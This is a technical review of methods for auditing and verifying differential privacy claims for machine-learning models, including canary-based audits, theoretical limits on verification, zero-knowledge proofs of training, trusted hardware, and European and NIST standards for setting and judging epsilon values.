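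Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, use the scores themselves instead of turning them into guesses. At each step, their auditor measures how far the noisy gradient points in a canary's direction, and then adds up the results. Over T steps, an included canary shifts this sum by about qTC, where q is the sampling probability, while the noise has a standard deviation of √T × σC. The ratio is roughly

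μ ≈ q√T / σ

Their CIFAR-10 experiment used 2,500 steps, a sampling probability of 8.2% and a noise multiplier of 2.62, which gives a mu of 1.56. This is close to the 1.57 that Gomez and colleagues calculated for another image classifier with the same epsilon of 8 and delta of 10⁻⁵.

The auditor fits one normal distribution to the scores of the included canaries and another to the rest. It then calculates the smallest epsilon compatible with the uncertainty in both. Agrawal and colleagues compared three methods on a correct program and on three faulty ones, all with a claimed epsilon of 8:

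| Program | True epsilon | Counting correct guesses | Testing the trade-off curve | Fitting normal distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping threshold | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice the stated number of steps | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the stated sampling probability | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

Counting guesses detected none of the errors, testing the curve detected two, and fitting normal distributions detected all three. The last row is especially useful because most of the tight many-model audits did not test the sampling. But the sum does not record which steps a canary entered, so this method would probably miss a program that shuffles its data but claims Poisson sampling.

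The improvement depends on the scores being normally distributed. Agrawal and colleagues checked this on their runs and found a good fit, except in the extreme tails, where they had few scores. Their stated 95% confidence is approximate because they estimated the uncertainty by resampling the scores. They describe a more cautious calculation that is exact if the scores are normal, but the bounds it gives are lower.

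### Why the score matters for a run like VaultGemma

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, an included canary took part in about 205 of the 2,500 steps, while a sequence in VaultGemma's training data took part in about four of 100,000 steps. For VaultGemma, the formula gives a mu of 0.02, which is far too small to measure with a few thousand canaries.

Suppose the gradient-accumulation mistake described earlier had made VaultGemma's noise eight times too small. The summed score would then have a mu of about 0.17. This is still below 0.33, the mu of a plain Gaussian mechanism with the claimed epsilon and delta, so the audit would not contradict the claim.

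An auditor would expose the mistake by scoring each canary by its largest single step instead of the sum. Whenever a canary entered a batch, it would shift its coordinate by 13 standard deviations, while the largest of 100,000 noise values would normally be below five, so the auditor would identify nearly every included canary. An auditor of a large language model should therefore use both scores and divide the permitted chance of error between them.

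### When the auditor sees only the final model

In *UniAud*, Liu and Xiong (2025) try to make canaries less dependent on each other when the auditor can see only the finished model's outputs. Each canary is a random input with a random label, so a model can learn it only by memorising it. The auditor compares the model's error on the canary's label with its error on another random label for the same input. This removes differences in difficulty between canaries, a problem that Steinke and colleagues had left open.

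With 2,000 canaries, they obtained these measurements on two image models. ViT-Base is a large model pretrained on other images.

| Canary | Small network, claimed epsilon 8 | Small network, no privacy | ViT-Base, claimed epsilon 8 | ViT-Base, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 image | 0.19 | 1.63 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 image with a wrong label | 1.22 | 1.73 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
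| Random input and label | 1.28 | 5.40 | 1.37 | 6.45 |

A low result can be misleading. With ordinary images, the audit measured an epsilon of only 0.02 for a ViT-Base model trained without any privacy protection. With random canaries, it measured 6.45 on the same kind of model, the highest value that 2,000 correct guesses can support. An auditor can discover that an attack is too weak by first testing it on a model trained without noise.

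Liu and Xiong obtained their best results with a simple two-layer network trained only on canaries. For a claimed epsilon of 8, they measured 3.06 with 2,000 canaries and up to 3.78 with 10,000. Such a test can reveal errors in the training program, but it does not audit the model that the developer will release.

One result, 1.09 for a claimed epsilon of 1, is not necessarily a violation. The auditor guesses which of two labels the model trained on, so the audit tests the effect of replacing a record. If the claimed epsilon was calculated for adding or removing a record, as is usual, the epsilon for replacing one could be as high as 2.

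A second version of the method audits a model while keeping it useful. It places a small random patch on some training images and adds a separate output layer that learns to match each patch with a random tag. This layer has little effect on the main task, whereas wrong labels damage a classifier because they contradict what it learns from other images. A pretrained image model audited this way lost almost no accuracy.

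### Audits of language models

Image audits do not carry over directly to text, because a language model already assigns higher probability to some word sequences than to others. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, which Ashwinee Panda and colleagues published in 2025, uses canaries with tokens that do not occur in the rest of the training data, so ordinary text cannot train the model to predict them. According to Liu and Xiong, this approach measured an epsilon of about 1.3 when the claimed epsilon was 4, at a delta of 10⁻⁵.

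Liu and Xiong changed the design by adding new tokens to GPT-2's vocabulary. Each canary repeats one new token many times and then repeats another. A model trained on the canary predicts the second token after the first. In their tests on dialogue data, these canaries gave higher bounds than Panda and colleagues' canaries at every number of canaries they tried.

*The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) describes a similar audit of Google's Gemma 2, fine-tuned on the same dialogue dataset. The audit used tokens already in the model's vocabulary but absent from the data, and its results differed little from the paper's results on images. The paper leaves open how best to design text canaries.

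Later work tried more natural canaries. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) uses another language model to write 30-token endings and keeps only the moderately surprising ones, with a perplexity between 28 and 110. It also tests canaries made of two tokens that each occur once in the data but never together, repeated as a pair 30 times.

Its procedure allows several copies of each canary in the training data. Copies make a canary easier to detect, but the auditor must then compare the result with the group privacy bound instead of the epsilon for one record.

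### Equal results for text, images and tables

A measured epsilon reflects how well the auditor could detect a particular canary, and the best canaries differ between kinds of data. A mislabeled image works as a canary for an image classifier, but ordinary text has no direct equivalent. New tokens work for text because the model has separate weights for each token, and only the canaries affect the new tokens' weights. A photograph has no weights of its own, so its gradient overlaps with those of other photographs.

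A text canary can also stand out because of its meaning. *ContextLeak* (2025) audits systems that put private examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them. Its canaries include random hexadecimal strings, rare words, and false statements such as "The sun rises from the west". The words in that statement are ordinary, but the model would strongly predict a different ending.

Tables allow fewer unusual records. A table with ten yes/no columns has only 1,024 possible rows, so 5,000 canaries would have to include duplicates. Extreme numbers may not work either, because many programs limit values to a fixed range before training. A new category might be dropped in the same step, or it might reveal that the program reads its category list from private data. An auditor can use rare combinations of valid values, but many of them will share columns and interfere with each other. Inserting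 gradients avoids these problems but skips the preprocessing, where many errors in tabular programs occur.

Audits of a text model and a table model could both measure an epsilon of 1.3 even though the real people in the two datasets face different risks. If the text canary used tokens that no real person would write and the table canary resembled an actual patient, real patients could be more exposed than real authors. Authors could instead be more exposed if they repeat their secrets in many sequences and each patient has only one row. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of memorisation in fine-tuned language models, warns against treating its measurements on artificial secrets as privacy guarantees for natural training records.

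An auditor comparing kinds of data should first test with inserted gradients. This test measures almost the same thing for every kind of data, so a large difference in results would suggest that the program or its settings are the cause. The auditor can then use canaries that resemble real records to find which people are more exposed.

### Models that are already deployed

An outside auditor usually starts work after training, when it is too late to add canaries. The auditor may still know some of the training records, for example because the developer named a public dataset. A membership test can compare these records with others that the model did not train on.

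*PANORAMIA* (2024) generates artificial records to use as non-members. It needs only part of the training data and does not change or retrain the model. On CIFAR-10, it measured more leakage from larger models, overfitted models and models with larger privacy parameters, as expected. However, it only estimates privacy loss and does not give a lower bound.

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) is meant to let outsiders test a developer's privacy claim without the developer's help. Its method uses a fixed model's outputs and records independently known to be in or out of the training data. This could make developers more accountable, since they currently control most of the evidence for their own claims.

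The coin-flip formula can mislead here because nobody flipped a coin to decide which records went into the training data. Suppose all the members are medical notes from before 2025 and nearly all the non-members are newer. Someone who looks only at dates and writing style might classify 950 of 1,000 notes correctly. The formula would then give an epsilon of at least 2.7, even though the guesser never consulted the model. Artificial records cause the same problem if they contain small flaws that real ones lack.

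The auditor could try to correct for the accuracy that is possible without the model. If a classifier can reach 95% accuracy from the notes alone, the odds of a correct guess are 19 to 1. If access to the model raises accuracy to 97%, the odds become about 32 to 1. When every note is equally easy to classify, this increase suggests an epsilon of at least ln(32/19), or about 0.5. But a better classifier might have reached 97% from the notes alone, in which case the model added nothing. The auditor would need to know the best possible accuracy without the model, and an experiment can measure only the classifiers that were tried.

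A website owner can restore the randomness before the model is trained by generating 10,000 random strings and publishing only one, chosen at random. After the model's release, the owner checks which of the 10,000 has the highest probability under the model. If the published string had no influence on the model, it would have a one in 10,000 chance of ranking first. Under VaultGemma's guarantee, that chance could rise to at most about 7.4 in 10,000 if the string was in only one training sequence.

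Ranking first would therefore be strong evidence against the claim. Any other rank would be hard to interpret, because the developer may never have collected the page. The test also requires access to the model's probabilities for chosen text, which open-weight models provide.

The auditor's access determines which conclusions are possible:

| What the auditor can use | What the auditor can conclude | Main limitation |
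|---|---|---|
| A deployed model's outputs, with known members and other records | An estimate of how much the model leaks | Other differences between the two groups can look like leakage |
| A deployed model's probabilities, with random strings published before training | The claim is probably false, if a published string ranks far too high | The developer may have skipped the page or trained on several copies |
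| A final model, with canaries included by coin flip | A lower bound on epsilon for that training run | The bound is often far below the claim, such as 1.3 for a claimed 4 |
| The training program, run once on the auditor's own canaries | A lower bound for the program, such as 3.1 for a claimed 8 | The test can miss errors that occur only in the real run |
| Every noisy gradient, with inserted canary gradients | A lower bound close to the claim, such as 6.7 for a claimed 8, and evidence of wrong noise, step counts or sampling rates | The tightest bounds assume normally distributed scores, and real records may be less exposed than the canaries |

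## What a passed audit leaves unproved, and what cryptographic proof adds

A single clear violation refutes a privacy claim. But an auditor tests only one pair of datasets, or one set of canaries, and scores the models in only one way, over a limited number of runs. The audit may therefore miss a violation that affects another record, shows up only under another score, or depends on an outcome that didn't occur in those runs.

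### A failure too rare to see

Suppose a developer claims an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 10⁻⁵. The training program works correctly except that once in 10,000 runs, perhaps after an unusual crash, it saves the training records in the model file. Its true delta is then at least 10⁻⁴, ten times the claim. An auditor who trains 2,000 models has only an 18% chance of seeing this happen. If the failure has probability p, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about ln(20)/p runs, or 3/p:

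| Claimed delta | Chance of failure in each run | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ (VaultGemma) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.7 billion |

Seeing one failure would not disprove the claim either. The claim in the first row allows a program to fail like this once in 100,000 runs, and such a program has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs. The auditor needs about 63,000 runs to tell the two programs apart reliably. Tramèr and colleagues trained more models than that to refute Backpropagation Clipping's claim, but their models were small digit classifiers. Audits that assume a Gaussian curve do not help, because they infer the rare outcomes from the common ones.

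### How many runs a verifier needs

Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, worked out how many runs are enough, in general, to test a privacy claim. Their verifier can run the program on any dataset, as often as necessary, but has access only to the outputs. It must accept a private program, and reject one that misses the claim by more than a margin α, each with probability at least two-thirds.

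If the claimed delta is zero, no number of runs is enough to prove the claim. Suppose a program gives some unusual output with a probability of 0.76 in a billion when a record is absent. If the probability when the record is present is 2.1 in a billion, the program can have an epsilon of 1. If that probability is instead 4 in a billion billion, epsilon is at least 19. Neither version is likely to produce the output in a million runs, so the verifier cannot tell them apart. However many runs the verifier does, the output could be too rare to appear.

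With a positive delta, the number of runs needed is finite but still very large. For claimed epsilons below about 0.69, the verifier needs at least on the order of 1/α² runs per dataset, where α is the excess in delta that it should detect. This is far more than 3/p because the excess may be in the probability of a common outcome. For example, detecting an excess of 10⁻⁵ may require distinguishing a probability of 60.001% from the 60% allowed under the claim, which takes on the order of ten billion runs.

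The number of runs needed also grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs. For a model with a million 16-bit weights, the number of possible outputs has nearly five million digits. Auditors avoid this problem by reducing each model to a single score, but they can then find only violations that affect the score.

Gilbert and McMillan also prove that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it. Suppose a verifier can detect, with r runs per dataset, that a program fails to hide which of two datasets it used. An attacker who has r outputs from an unknown one of the two can generate r more from a known candidate and give both groups to the verifier. If both groups come from the same dataset, they look perfectly private and the verifier accepts. If they come from different datasets, it rejects. The attacker can therefore identify the unknown dataset from the verifier's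 answer. This means a verifier can guarantee to catch only violations that an attacker could exploit with the same number of outputs.

This is somewhat reassuring, since attackers usually see one model rather than thousands. But a single file is enough for an attacker who happens to receive the faulty one in 10,000.

A developer can make verification easier by describing the output probabilities in advance, even if the verifier doesn't trust the description. For n possible outputs, checking a description takes roughly √n/α² runs, compared with n/α² for estimating the probabilities from scratch. Even the smaller number is infeasible for a neural network's weights. Gilbert and McMillan conclude that either the verifier must accept a weaker guarantee or the developer must reveal more.

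### Which statements an audit can test

Shi and Ma (2025), in *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting*, separate two errors an auditor can make: accusing a program that meets its privacy claim and passing one that doesn't. They can limit false accusations without assuming anything about the outputs. Their test sorts the outputs from two neighbouring datasets and checks at every threshold whether an attacker's error rates are lower than the claimed trade-off curve allows. With 1,000 runs per dataset and a 5% chance of a false accusation, the test allows a margin of 7.5 percentage points on each rate for random variation.

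They prove that no auditor can limit the other error in the same way. If the chance of a false accusation is 5%, there is some violation that the auditor will miss at least 95% of the time, however many runs it uses and however far the program is from its claim. For that violation, the audit is no better than rejecting one program in 20 at random. The theorem allows outputs to be any real number, so they may never repeat, and a finite sample may not show which outputs are more likely with one dataset than with the other.

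Auditing is more reliable if the auditor can assume that larger outputs are always stronger evidence for the same dataset. Gaussian noise with a fixed variance and Laplace noise with a fixed scale both have this property. Under this assumption, the chance of missing a violation of a given size falls towards zero as the number of runs grows. An audit can therefore test whether a Gaussian mechanism adds enough noise to hide a particular record, but not whether an unknown program is private. Shi and Ma also consider only one pair of datasets at a time.

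### What the auditor's attack does not know

Membership attacks usually compare the target with reference records from the same population. In *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025) point out that existing attacks use about as many reference records as the training set contains, and show that this can be far too few.

The analysis covers an algorithm that publishes the average of n normally distributed records plus noise. Let ρ be the size of the noise relative to the natural variation between records. An attacker may need on the order of n + n²ρ² reference records to do slightly better than guessing. With 10,000 training records and a ρ of 0.1, this is about a million, or 100 times the size of the training set. An attacker who knows how the values in a record vary together needs only about 100 reference records. These figures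 leave out constant factors and apply to records with about a million values each.

An audit with a standard attack may thus find little leakage where a better-informed attacker would find much more. The problem is probably worse for web text and photographs, which anyone can collect by the million, than for scans of a rare disease. It matters less when the auditor inserts gradients, because the auditor then knows what to look for. Haghifam and colleagues proved their result only for averages, so the size of its effect on audits of neural networks is unknown.

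### Why having the code is not enough

An auditor with the code does not have to guess from outputs whether a program is private, but no procedure can correctly decide this for every program. Gaboardi, Nissim and Purser (2019) note in *The Complexity of Verifying Loop-Free Programs as Differentially Private* that the problem is undecidable in general.

It is always possible to determine whether a program without loops is differentially private, but doing so can take impossibly long. A brute-force check goes through every pair of neighbouring datasets and counts how many of the program's random choices lead to each output. A program that takes 100 yes/no records and flips 100 coins has about 10³⁰ possible datasets, and about 10³⁰ sequences of flips for each.

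Gaboardi and colleagues show that a fast way to check every program's privacy guarantee is unlikely to exist, by encoding a hard logic problem in a small program. The program picks random values for two groups of variables, x and y, and publishes x together with a secret bit. It sometimes flips the bit first, with a probability that depends on a logical formula. Its epsilon is at most ln(3), or about 1.1, exactly when no choice of x makes the formula true for more than half of the choices of y. A fast way to check the guarantee would therefore also quickly solve this logic problem, which is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Even approximating epsilon is NP-hard.

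These results concern worst-case programs. DP-SGD repeats one simple step whose privacy loss researchers have already analysed, so a privacy accountant can calculate its epsilon within seconds or minutes. An outsider still needs evidence, beyond the developer's word, that a particular run followed those steps. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026) prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that black-box tests cannot rule out a dishonest trainer.

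### Proving the training instead of testing it

Hospitals and companies often cannot share their data and may not want to share their models. Proof of training uses two cryptographic tools so that the developer doesn't have to show either to an inspector. A commitment hides a value but prevents the developer from changing it later. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer convince a verifier that a calculation on hidden values is correct without revealing them.

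For DP-SGD, the process works roughly like this:

1. The developer commits to every training record.
2. The developer and the verifier generate the random numbers for the noise together.
3. The developer proves that each update follows from the committed data, with the right gradients, clipping and noise.
4. The verifier checks the proofs and works out epsilon from the settings.

The second step matters because neither side can safely choose the noise alone. A developer could choose values close to zero, and a verifier who knew the noise could subtract it. So the developer commits to random bits, say 1011, and the verifier replies with others, say 0110. Combining the two, with a 1 wherever the bits differ, gives 1101. The result is random as long as at least one of them chose honestly, and only the developer knows it. A public table is then used to convert such bits into Gaussian noise.

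The cryptographic proof covers the run that produced the model, so nobody has to estimate how often other runs fail. It also provides an upper bound on epsilon, which an audit cannot provide.

In *Confidential-DPproof*, Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind as an alternative to audits. They trained a model on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 91% accuracy and a certified epsilon of 0.55 at a delta of 10⁻⁵, and this took about 100 hours. *VeriDP*, a more recent system, produces compact proofs of every DP-SGD step, including the gradients, clipping and noise.

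### Certified differential privacy

A protocol between two parties needs its own definition of privacy, because either party may cheat. Bell, Goldwasser, Kim and Watson proposed one in 2024, called certified DP, which has three conditions:

- If both parties are honest, the result is (ε, δ)-DP and the protocol always finishes.
- If only the developer is honest, the result is still (ε, δ)-DP, whatever the verifier does.
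- If only the verifier is honest, the result is (ε, δ + C · γ)-DP, where γ is the chance that the verifier detects a problem and stops. C is a constant, which equals e^ε for the protocols here.

The last condition links the damage a dishonest developer can do to the risk of getting caught. To raise delta to 0.5 at an epsilon of 1, a developer has to accept at least an 18% chance that the verifier stops the protocol, since 0.5/e is about 0.18. A stopped protocol should count against the developer, who could otherwise keep trying until a dishonest run got through.

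The condition also assumes that the developer has limited computing power and cannot break the cryptography. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* notes that the 2024 construction handled only counting queries, which are much simpler than training a model.

### From 100 hours to three

Proofs for DP-SGD are slow because the verifier has to check nearly all of the training. To confirm that an update used the right batch, the verifier has to know the correct gradient for that batch. Bell and colleagues avoid this by checking the solution rather than the training steps that led to it.

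Their method works for convex problems, in which the error has the shape of a bowl with no separate dips to get stuck in. Logistic regression, a simple way to sort examples into two classes, is one example. The method divides n records into k phases, where k is log₂(n) rounded up. The first phase uses half of the records, the next a quarter, and so on. In phase i, the developer looks for weights w that come close to minimising

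average error on the phase's records + ‖w − previous weights‖² / (ηᵢnᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of records in the phase and ηᵢ is a step size that shrinks from one phase to the next. The second term keeps the new weights near the old ones and makes the objective curve more sharply, so a single record cannot move its minimum far. If no record's gradient is longer than L, changing one record moves the minimum by at most 2Lηᵢ.

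The developer then proves that the total gradient at the chosen weights is at most 2L/(nᵢk) long. In a steep bowl, a gradient this small means the weights are within Lηᵢ/k of the lowest point. Changing one record can therefore move the chosen weights by at most 2Lηᵢ + 2Lηᵢ/k, which is never more than 4Lηᵢ. The noise is scaled to hide a shift of that size. The verifier doesn't need to know how the developer found the weights, because even a developer who looked at records from other phases could not have moved them outside this small region.

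Each record belongs to at most one phase, so the verifier checks about n gradients in total. Training on 60,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, involves 16 phases and 12,544 noise values. Verification took about three hours on a laptop, for epsilons from 0.17 to 1.67. Almost all of that time was spent on the gradients, because each noise value takes only about 0.15 milliseconds at a typical setting.

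Bell and colleagues compare this with about 100 hours for Confidential-DPproof, which they say trained a logistic regression on features from an existing extractor. The comparison is only approximate because they say the test used MNIST, while the Confidential-DPproof abstract gives the same time for CIFAR-10. The speed-up is still large, partly because there are fewer gradients and noise values.

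Verifying the private model took hours, while training it took under 20 seconds on a graphics processor. The paper's title calls the verification efficient, and the paper describes it as requiring less computation than training. Verification does require fewer gradients than training when training needs more than one pass over the data.

Communication requirements are also uncertain. Bell and colleagues estimate that verification over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take 6.9 hours, compared with 5.5 hours on a single machine of the same type. But they also list about 132,000 gigabits of traffic, which would take 15 days to send at that speed, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

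They suggest using a public source of random bits, such as the one NIST runs, so that anyone who trusts it can check the record of the protocol later. A hospital's patients would then not have to rely on a verifier the hospital picked. The version they tested does not yet offer this.

The theory does not cover deep networks, whose error has many separate low points. A developer could still use the method to train the last layer of an existing network on private images or text, or to fit a simple model to a table. The time required grows with the number of records and features. A table with a million patients and 784 columns would take about two days on the same laptop. If a language model's gradients took as long per weight as these, one pass over VaultGemma's sequences would take about 85 million years. Many machines and better proofs could shorten this enormously, but not to a practical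 length with current methods.

### Trusted hardware

A developer can also show which program ran by using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted and can sign a statement identifying the software inside it. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) proposed combining such hardware with open-source code, so that outsiders could verify the privacy of computations on data from people's phones. Daly and colleagues announced in October 2026 that Google now trains Gboard models this way.

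Before uploading data, a phone checks that a public log lists both the software that manages the encryption keys and an access policy for the data. The policy contains the full text of the training program. The phone then encrypts its data, and the key service releases the decryption key only to protected hardware that runs exactly this program. In Google's older system, phone owners could, with some effort, inspect the software on their own devices, but they could not inspect what happened on the server.

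The key service also tracks how far training has got. Suppose a program publishes a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. If Google could restart it from round 150, the program would publish the models for rounds 160 to 200 again with fresh noise, and comparing the two versions would reveal more about the data. The key service therefore allows a restart only from rounds 200 to 205.

Protected hardware can handle much larger models than zero-knowledge proofs can. Daly and colleagues have used it to train models with up to ten million parameters, and one English model took three weeks. The largest is a hundredth the size of VaultGemma, and they expect that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected environment.

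In exchange, people have to trust the chips. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes the guarantees of a related system as "subject to the correctness of" protected environments in processors from AMD, Intel and others. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current chips have known security limitations and that an operator may learn something from side channels, such as the timing of a computation. Phone owners also have to trust that the software on their phones makes the checks.

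*DIST-FL* (2026) finds that a server's operator can still attack existing protocols of this type by manipulating the protected environment's inputs and outputs, or by returning the environment to an earlier state. Google's restart rule addresses the second attack.

Signed statements also identify a program without showing that it is private. The sample program in the paper by Daly and colleagues, which only illustrates the interface, adds a random whole number from −10 to 10 to a running total. If one person's data changes the total by 1, then one time in 21 the published number could not have occurred without that person's data. Protected hardware would run this program just as it would run a correct one. Someone still has to read the code, which involves all the difficulties of inspecting a training run, and repeat the work when the code changes. *DataGuard* (2026) lists the need to verify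 and sign every modification as one of the approach's practical problems, and describes DP guarantees against an untrusted training application as an open problem.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of training shows that the developer knows some dataset that produces the model. *ZKBoost*, a system for proving the training of decision-tree models, defines soundness this way. The dataset doesn't have to be the one the developer describes. A hospital could leave out difficult patients or commit to invented records, and the proof would still be valid. It could also calculate each record partly from other patients' data before committing to it. The proof would then show that each committed record had limited influence on the model, but one patient's data could affect many records.

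*Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* treats input authenticity as a separate problem and assumes a trusted source that authenticates the data. Authentication is easier for some kinds of data than for others. A scanner or a laboratory could sign each result when it is produced, but nobody signs web text. If phones upload their own data to protected hardware, the developer can't alter it on the way, although the phones' software still determines what they send.

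The proof also doesn't cover anything that happened before the commitment, such as training other layers of the model on the same patients' data without noise, or earlier runs the developer used to choose the settings. Bell and colleagues leave open whether anyone can verify private tuning efficiently.

The verifier also cannot tell whether a record is the right unit of privacy. If a hospital commits to one row per visit, the proof shows that training limited the influence of each visit, not of each patient. A developer could in principle prove that no patient number appears more than four times, but this helps only if each patient has one number.

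Finally, the verifier checks an epsilon of 100 the same way it checks the 0.55 in Confidential-DPproof, and someone else has to decide which values are acceptable.

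## Setting a privacy standard and deciding whether a model meets it

A certifier who trusts a model's epsilon still needs a limit to compare it with. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no data protection authority that has set values for the parameters of differential privacy (DP). Official bodies have instead published both advice on evaluating DP claims and legal tests of anonymity that do not depend on epsilon.

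### NIST's guidelines

The most detailed official advice is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). NIST released the final version as Special Publication 800-226 in March 2025, partly to carry out a presidential order on AI. It covers machine learning as well as published statistics.

The NIST guidelines arrange what a reviewer should check as a pyramid, in which each layer depends on the ones below. For example, an epsilon of 1 gives little protection if anyone can copy the raw data from an unprotected server. *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the company Captain Compliance, lists the items to check as privacy parameters, the unit of privacy, algorithm design, utility, bias, trust models, security and data collection.

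Near and colleagues also describe "privacy hazards", common mistakes in turning the mathematics into working systems. According to Captain Compliance, the guidelines recommend well-tested libraries because custom code can contain rounding errors or reveal data through its timing. The guidelines also recommend protecting all of a user's data as the safest default, because hiding a single latte purchase does not hide a habit of buying one every day.

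In its guidelines, NIST warns that epsilon values above 10 may not give meaningful protection, especially to people with unusual data. It does not set a limit, however, and treats the choice of parameters as an open research question. Gary Howarth, one of the guidelines' authors, told NIST's news service that there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness". NIST has not set up a certification scheme with the guidelines either, and Captain Compliance describes standardisation and certification as future goals.

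Privacy losses add up over multiple releases. The summary by Captain Compliance makes one serious error in claiming that DP can handle multiple releases without compounding the risk.

### Other standards and procedures

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has two standards on removing identities from data. ISO/IEC 20889 (2018) defines terms and classifies techniques, and ISO/IEC 27559 (2022) provides a general framework.

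Laboratories that test food or water can check their methods on samples with known contents and compare results with each other. Brännvall and colleagues know of no similar arrangements for organisations that test for re-identification. NIST asks US agencies to document that they validated their tests, but does not explain how.

Some authorities already approve models case by case. Findata, the Finnish authority for the secondary use of health data, asks anyone who wants to take a trained model out of a secure environment to complete a 28-question form. One question is whether the applicant has tested the model's resistance to attacks. Findata then assesses the risk.

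### When European law treats a model as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not cover anonymous data, so developers have a strong reason to call their models anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, held in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data, directly or through queries, is insignificant for every person concerned.

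PSCE's opinion *Processing personal data in AI models* says authorities should consider privacy techniques such as DP alongside attack tests and the developer's records. It cautions that passing an attack test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test.

In July 2026, the board published a draft of the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The consultation closed on 30 October, so the final text may differ. The draft sets out three criteria:

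- **No Record Isolation.** The data contain no unique combination of attributes that relates to one person.
- **No Linkage.** Nobody can connect a person's record to other data about them.
- **No Inference.** Nobody can draw a conclusion about a person that depends on that person's data and could affect their rights or interests.

Data that meet all three count as anonymous. Data that fail one need further analysis.

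The third criterion matters most for models. To check it, the EDPB suggests comparing a result made from the full dataset with one made without John Smith's data. If an inference about him works equally well with both, it reflects the population and does not count against the developer. A bank may therefore learn from old loans that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and apply this to a new customer whose data it never used. DP also distinguishes inferences about the population from those that depend on one person's data.

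### What an epsilon can contribute to the European test

This comparison closely resembles the definition of differential privacy (DP), although Brännvall and colleagues note that the draft never mentions DP. They ask under what conditions a formal guarantee could satisfy the third criterion.

One condition concerns the unit of privacy. The EDPB uses "record" to mean all the values known to relate to one individual, so an epsilon for one scan or one text sequence is not an epsilon for a record in this sense. The technical explanation in the draft goes further and removes all data relating to John Smith. Read literally, this includes what other people wrote about him. In the earlier example of Anna's divorce, her friends' emails would also have to be removed, and even a guarantee for each author does not cover that.

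Epsilon must also be small enough, but the EDPB gives no number. Under the odds rule, an epsilon of 2 can raise an attacker's belief from 50% to 88%, but a belief that starts at one in 10,000 stays below one in 1,000. The EDPB considers a re-identification technique successful when its answer is precise and reliable enough to distinguish a person and treat them differently. An epsilon of 2 could therefore be low enough for a secret that is hard to guess but too high for a yes/no diagnosis.

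A formal guarantee has an advantage over testing because it covers every person. Brännvall and colleagues illustrate the weakness of testing with a membership test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000. Applied to 1,000 training records, the test should produce about one false alarm. Two or three flags could easily occur by chance, so only four or more count as evidence of a leak. For a 95% chance of reaching four, about seven records must leak, even if the test catches every leaking record. If it catches half of them, about 13 must leak. A test can therefore miss several exposed people, although the law requires the risk to each person to be insignificant.

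A guarantee also suits published weights better than an attack test does, because the weights cannot be withdrawn and better attacks may appear years later. A correct DP guarantee still holds against those attacks, which a test run today cannot measure. An epsilon can therefore be strong evidence of anonymity if it covers all the data about a person and keeps the chance of learning their secrets low. Whether that chance is "insignificant" remains a legal judgement.

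### Registries and labels

Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan instead proposed a public Epsilon Registry, where organisations would record their epsilon, their design choices and the context in which they use DP. Their proposal drew on 2016 interviews with 11 people who worked on DP at seven organisations.

Dibia and colleagues describe several later efforts. The company Oblivious runs a registry of deployments, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines keeps an informal list, and the Wikimedia Foundation documents how it protects its page-view statistics. The unit of privacy is not always clear in registries, and some entries put it under a general heading such as "scope".

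Dibia and colleagues interviewed 12 DP experts from ten organisations in 2024 to find out what a standard label should contain. The experts agreed that a label needs privacy parameters, and most also stressed the unit of privacy. One expected a label to make companies admit that their "user-level" protection covers devices rather than users. Ten liked the idea of a two-layer label, with a summary for the public and technical details below. Some suggested putting labels for machine learning into model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models.

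They agreed much less on acceptable values. Their suggestions for epsilon ranged from 0.001 to 20. Five considered values up to 4 to be common or ideal, two accepted values up to 10, and one thought values up to 20 might be acceptable for data with many attributes.

The suggestions for delta differed even more. One expert proposed 1/√n for a dataset of n records, and another proposed 1/(n log n). For a million records, 1/√n is one in 1,000, far above the usual ceiling of 1/n. A label that gives only epsilon could therefore hide a very weak guarantee.

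Dibia and colleagues recruited a small sample of experts through their own network, a DP mailing list and recommendations from participants, so the agreement on disclosure may reflect the views of people who already value DP. Several experts also had doubts. One feared that readers would compare the numbers and draw wrong conclusions, and another called privacy parameters "close to useless" in practice because the values are often very large.

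### Informal tiers and deployed values

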